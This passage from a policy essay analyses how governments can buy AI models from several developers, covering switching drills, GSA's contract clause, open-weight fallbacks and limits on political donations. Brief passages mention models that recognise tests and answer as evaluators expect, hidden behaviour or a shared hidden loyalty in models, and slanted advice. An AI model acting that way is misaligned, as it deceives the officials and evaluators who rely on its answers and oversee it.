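A developer is also more likely than Andersen to survive its punishment. Andersen's conviction drove away its private clients, so investors and companies lost an auditor for good. If a government merely stops buying from a developer, the firm can survive on its other customers, and the government can take it back later, as HHS did with Anthropic. This makes a ban less damaging to impose, and so more credible, but the developer has less to fear from it.

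A ban is least useful when every supplier commits the same abuse. If all four developers overcounted tokens, switching between them would not reveal the overcharge, and the government could not exclude them all. To detect the overcharge, an agency would need its own record of what it had sent and received, which the Ministry of Justice did not have.

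## Which ways of buying from several developers work best?

Keeping its own log of what it sends to a model and what comes back is one of the cheapest ways an agency can protect itself against a supplier. Other measures, such as running two models side by side or building a public one, cost much more. A developer can gain power over prices, over permitted uses, over officials through its model's advice, and over the law, and no single measure limits all four.

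### Two models on the same task

Overlapping supply mainly limits a developer's power over prices and refusals, and lets officials compare two models' advice. Its effect on price depends on how much work the ministry can move between developers. Suppose the ministry has 500,000 claims a year and will pay at most £50 for each, and each claim costs Arden or Brook £40 to process. If both charge £50 and share the work equally, each earns £2.5 million a year.

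Suppose the ministry guarantees each firm 45 per cent of the claims and gives the other 10 per cent to the lower bidder. If Arden cuts its price to £48, it handles 275,000 claims and earns £8 on each, or £2.2 million, so it has no reason to cut. If the ministry guarantees each firm only 25 per cent, the same cut brings Arden 375,000 claims and £3 million, so both firms have a reason to undercut each other when the ministry divides the next year's work.

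The guarantee still costs the ministry money. Either firm could ignore the contested half, charge £50 for each of its 125,000 guaranteed claims and earn £1.25 million. Winning the contested half would earn it more only if the price stayed above about £43.30. The ministry therefore pays at least £3.30 a claim above cost, or 8 per cent, to keep a second model in use. Without a guarantee the price might fall to £40, but the loser would handle no claims, so the ministry's alternative would be untested.

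The best evidence for changing suppliers' shares every year is the fighter-engine contest of the 1980s, and no government seems to have run a similar contest between AI models. Some governments instead offer their staff a choice of models. By August 2025, GSA's own chatbot, GSAi, gave employees models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. Staff can learn a lot from trying several models, but their impressions don't show whether a second model could take over a particular job.

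### Owning everything except the model

An agency can make switching cheaper by owning the software around the model. In the design that Wei and Shu propose for armed forces, the state's software chooses which model gets each task, checks the answer against the state's rules and passes doubtful cases to a person. It also records which model and version gave each answer. Models return their answers in a common format, so if the ministry used this design, its caseworkers would see the same form, with a recommended decision and the evidence for it, whether Arden's model or Brook's had filled it in.

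This limits developers' power over prices and refusals, and the state can keep an old version of a model running until it has tested the new one. Wei and Shu argue for the design but have not tested it. It also has drawbacks. A common format leaves out features that only one developer offers, and an instruction that works well with one model may work badly with another. The second problem is greater for AI agents, which follow long written instructions about steps and tools. A ministry that stores those instructions in its own files, instead of in a developer's settings, can at least rewrite them for another model.

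The ministry needs its own tests to know whether the rewriting has worked. Suppose it tests both models on 2,000 old claims whose correct outcome it knows, and Arden's model gets 95 per cent right and Brook's 93 per cent. Chance alone would typically shift the gap between them by about 0.75 points, so Arden's lead is probably real. With only 200 claims, chance would typically shift it by about 2.4 points, more than the gap itself. Vought tells agencies to use test data that resembles real cases and that vendors cannot see.

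The ministry could use drills to measure how long a switch takes. Twice a year, it could send a day's claims to Brook at short notice and time the return to normal speed and accuracy. In the earlier £100 million example, a three-month delay stopped Brook from affecting Arden's price. If practice cut the delay to one month, switching would be worth 55 − 10 = £45 million. Arden would have to match that by cutting its price from £60 million to £55 million, so drills would pay for themselves if they cost less than £5 million a year.

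Banks in the European Union already do something similar. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to write and test exit plans for their important technology suppliers. HHS's forced move off Claude was in effect an unplanned test of switching suppliers, and HHS later wanted Claude back, which suggests that the replacement was not as good.

### What contracts can secure

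Contract terms can limit price rises at renewal, sudden changes to a model and obstacles to leaving. Vought's memorandum tells agencies to cover all of these. Contracts must address the transfer of knowledge and data to a successor, rights to code written for the agency, and clear pricing. Agencies may require vendors to return to an older version if a new one performs worse. The memorandum suggests favouring vendors that don't use minimum spending commitments or exclusive discounts.

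GSA went further in March 2026, when it published a first draft of a standard clause for contracts to supply large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026) explains that the draft would have stopped contractors from citing company policy to refuse requests, which would have extended the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic to civilian contracts. The next draft, in June, pulled back from a licence to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose", according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

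The strongest objection to the June draft came from companies that sell systems built on other firms' models. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argued that most contractors neither own nor operate the model, so they cannot guarantee its neutrality or make its developer disclose how it works. The coalition represents contractors, who want less liability. But its point matters because the largest federal AI contractors are integrators, and an agency that contracts only with an integrator has no commitments from the developer.

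GSA heard similar complaints at a public session on 14 July. Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, reports that speakers called the notice periods for model changes impractical and objected that the government could judge models by undisclosed tests. The second objection is weak, because a developer could train its model to pass a test it had seen. A better criticism was that models may recognise a test and answer as the evaluators expect. Speakers also pointed out that a contractor often has no contract with the publisher of an open-weight model, so it cannot pass on any obligations. The contractors' association PSC (2026) called this part of the draft unworkable.

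GSA issued the clause on 28 September, and it took effect for new GSA solicitations on 19 October. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) sets out its main exit terms. Contractors must let agencies export their data in open or standard formats, and must give 30 days' notice before replacing a model. If a developer retires a model, the contractor must tell the government within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the successor. At the end of the contract, the contractor must delete the government's data and any versions of the model trained for the government, unless an official directs otherwise. An agency that had not asked for a copy would lose them when it changed supplier.

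The final clause also lets the government suspend a model at any time. After a termination for cause, a contractor pays at most 25 per cent of the order's value to remove the system, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors now need to pass the clause on only to subcontractors that handle government data. The clause still overrides vendors' commercial terms, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026).

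Rules against slanted advice have proved harder to write. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) required agencies to put neutrality terms into their language-model contracts. Hickok's *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026) criticises the OMB guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves. GSA's clause now asks only for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, but the government may still check models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that officials could use this phrase to reject models whose answers they dislike. Politicians could then use a term meant to limit a developer's influence to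 exert their own.

It is too early to know whether the clause works, and both sets of rules have large gaps. Vought's memorandum exempts the intelligence agencies and AI that is part of a national security system. GSA's clause covers only GSA's own procurements. The Pentagon accounts for almost all the potential value of federal AI contracts, although some of its AI is ordinary office software.

State buyers often neglect such terms. Kim and Kesari's *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (2026) classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah, and found that 77 per cent were boilerplate and 5.3 per cent dealt with transparency. In a separate dataset of more than 600 state contracts, the average length was seven years, far longer than any developer's lead is likely to last. Open Contracting Partnership's *Best practices in AI procurement* recommends short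 initial terms and a right to terminate at 60 to 90 days' notice. A vendor may charge more for a contract that is easier to leave, so an agency should weigh the higher price against the cost of being locked in.

### A fallback the government controls

Running an open-weight model on government machines limits developers' power to refuse or withdraw service more firmly than any contract can, because nobody outside the government can switch the model off. It also caps what developers can charge for work the model does well. It has no effect on lobbying, and the model's advice can be slanted like any other model's, though the government's own experts can examine its parameters.

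The main drawback is lower quality on the hardest tasks, such as finding software flaws. Running the model is also expensive. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill 1.4 terabytes of memory when stored at half a byte each, about as much as ten of Nvidia's H200 chips hold. Those chips would sit mostly idle until an emergency unless the agency also used the model for routine work.

A model on a closed network can't send data to its developer, but the government has to secure the machines and install new versions itself. The model could also contain hidden behaviour that testing misses. FedScoop explains that under GSA's clause, contractors need not pass on the foreign-control requirements to the makers of fully open models, who publish their code and training data as well as their parameters. Developers of open-weight models, who publish only the parameters, get no such exception, and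 they include the makers of many of the best models.

Several countries are trying to reduce their dependence on foreign developers:

- In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a public model with open training data. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, about a fortieth as many as Kimi K3.
- South Korea chose five teams in August 2025 to build models with public support, then eliminated two in January 2026. One of them had used part of a Chinese model.
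- In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced an agreement with the French developer Mistral to run its models on infrastructure that France controls.

Switzerland's approach gives a state the most control, but it produces a model well behind the best ones. South Korea's contest is the closest to buying from several developers, because the government can compare rival teams and stop paying the weaker ones. France's agreement is cheaper for the state than building a model, but Mistral could gain the same influence over France that American developers might have in other countries. For an ordinary ministry, a good open-weight model that it has already tested is probably a better fallback than a national model built from scratch.

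### Staff who can judge a model

All of these measures need officials who can test models, write contracts and manage a change of vendor. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 19 employees who oversee AI purchases in seven American cities. Five of the cities could not build their own AI tools. Employees said they lacked leverage over vendors, which knew far more about the products than the cities did. Purchasing rules based on cost let staff acquire cheap or free AI without the usual checks, so offers like the federal one-dollar deals could avoid scrutiny. Most of the cities were large, and smaller ones probably have even less expertise.

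Cities and states can gain bargaining power by buying together. Kim and Kesari report that more than four in five state AI contracts in the larger dataset went through one shared purchasing platform. But sharing a contract also spreads any weakness in it to everyone who uses it. A coalition that San José started in 2023 now has over 3,000 members across 900 agencies. It shares expertise without requiring everyone to sign the same deal, and it keeps vendors off its procurement committee.

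Michigan's experience shows why changing supplier is not enough. Between 2013 and 2015, an automated system wrongly accused more than 34,000 unemployed people of fraud. The state later replaced it with one from another company, Deloitte, under a ten-year contract. Kim and Kesari found that neither contract had meaningful terms for bias testing or independent audits.

Toh and Mullins want the Pentagon to rebuild its expertise in the most important parts of its AI, especially the data systems that models learn from, while still buying commercial technology. Goodwin and Salem go further, wanting civil servants to design and develop the tools so that agencies need not depend on private companies' models. They also value civil servants' ability to warn Congress early when officials use AI unlawfully, since suppliers can't be relied on to do so.

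Toh and Mullins's aim is more achievable. A team of 20 people at £150,000 each would cost £3 million a year, which it could recover through a 5 per cent price cut on a £60 million contract. Developing a frontier model costs far more than any ministry can pay. But US federal policy currently discourages agencies from building even smaller tools. GovWin IQ's *OMB Pressures Agencies Away from Custom Solutions Toward Commercial Offerings* reports that agencies had to list their recent non-commercial contracts by May 2026 and justify any above $10 million.

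### Limits on political money

No purchasing method does much to limit developers' influence over the law, so governments also restrict suppliers' political donations. American law bars federal contractors from contributing to federal elections from the start of negotiations until the contract ends. The ban dates from 1940, and the D.C. Circuit unanimously upheld its main provisions in 2015. The ban also covers donations to super PACs, and in 2017 the Federal Election Commission fined Suffolk Construction, a Boston builder, $34,000 for giving $200,000 to one that supported Hillary Clinton.

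A fine of 17 per cent of the gift is a weak deterrent, and companies have legal ways round the ban. As the 2026 midterms showed, executives and investors can give their own money, and a company can fund a nonprofit that promotes its views without spending the money on elections. The ban applies to whoever holds the contract, so it may not cover a developer that sells only through a reseller.

Finance already has a stricter rule. The SEC bars an investment firm from charging a public pension fund for two years if a senior employee gives more than a small sum to an official who can influence the choice of the fund's managers. A similar rule for AI would cover some personal gifts, but not the donations to independent groups that dominated the 2026 campaign. It would also restrict the political freedom of people who may sincerely believe that AI needs more or less regulation. And if it disqualified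 one of only four developers, the government would lose a supplier. A milder step would be to publish executives' large gifts alongside their companies' contracts, though most donations to super PACs are already public.

### One project or one supervised supplier

A government could build frontier AI in a single national project instead of managing several developers. In November 2024 the US commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project. A single project would avoid the expense of training several similar models and give foreign spies fewer targets. It could also slow down for safety without losing customers to a rival, and its leaders would answer to elected politicians rather than shareholders.

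But a project that answers to a president also gives that president more power. Officials would have no second model to compare with the first for signs of slant, and there would be no second group of engineers to refuse an unlawful order. Forethought's fear that an entire workforce of AI systems could share one hidden loyalty applies most strongly to a single project. Judging by Anthropic's computing bills, the project would also be so expensive that few countries could afford it without partners. If it were staffed by a developer's former employees and ran on rented clouds, the government might still depend on companies.

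Supervising one private supplier would be less drastic. Britain does this in defence, where a 2014 law lets the Ministry of Defence inspect suppliers' costs on large contracts awarded without competition, and an independent office recommends a standard profit rate. Similar rules could require an AI supplier to continue the service and open its model to public inspectors, who could examine one model more thoroughly than four. This could work well for prices, but the government would have no rival's costs to compare, and the supplier might hide its profits, as G4S did. The company would also have a strong reason to concentrate its lobbying on its one regulator.

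The state's ability to take over a supplier's work matters more than the inspections. In July 2021 Britain's defence ministry took back the management of its nuclear-warhead establishment from a group of companies that included Lockheed Martin and Serco, which it could do because the state owned the sites. For AI, the equivalent would be holding a copy of the model and enough computers to run it. If the government had both, a single supervised supplier might suit a highly sensitive task that only one developer can do well. For most government work, several good models already exist, so relying on one supplier would bring little benefit.

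### A plan for one agency

Suppose the ministry pays Arden £12 million a year to handle 40,000 disability claims a month, £7 million to answer letters and £1 million to draft regulations. A stoppage would do the most harm in claims, and slanted advice would matter most in regulations. The ministry could therefore have a second developer do those two tasks as well and leave the letters with one. The costs below are rough assumptions.

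| Part of the work | Duplicated? | Extra cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Disability claims | Yes, Arden and Brook each have a guaranteed quarter | £1.0 million |
| A 2 per cent sample of claims | Yes, both models assess each one | £0.2 million |
| Urgent claims | Yes, an open-weight model is ready to take over | £1.5 million |
| Drafting regulations | Yes, two models work from the same evidence | £1.0 million |
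| Letters | No | None |
| Interface, logs and test cases | No, the ministry owns one set | Included in the staff cost |
| Engineers and testers | No, one team of 12 | £1.8 million |
| Two switching drills | Not applicable | £0.3 million |

The plan adds £5.8 million a year, or 29 per cent, to the cost. Arden and Brook should run on different clouds, or one outage could stop both. If the developer whose model answers letters leaves, the other can take over through the same interface, and a delay of a few days would do little harm. Officials should draft rules that affect AI developers without using either company's model, because both models may favour lenient rules.

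In the earlier bargaining example, a credible rival cut the price by 17 to 42 per cent, which would save £2 million to £5 million on the claims contract. The guaranteed shares will reduce that saving, so the lower figure is safer. That leaves £3.8 million to justify as insurance. Under the invented probabilities used earlier, a second American developer cuts the yearly risk of losing the service from 6.9 to 2.2 per cent. The insurance is worth buying if a stoppage would do at least a little over £80 million of harm.

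A three-month stoppage would affect 120,000 people if staff could not decide claims by hand. To justify this plan, the ministry would have to value the harm to each person at about £680, which seems plausible for people waiting for money to live on. An agency that uses AI only to summarise meetings could not justify the plan, and would do better with one short contract and its own copy of the data.

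The ministry should also check its drill results before paying for a third developer. In the £100 million example, Brook stops being a credible alternative once a switch takes two months. If the drills suggest that a full switch would take longer than that, the ministry should fix whatever is slowing the switch, because adding Crane would probably just give the ministry two untested replacements.
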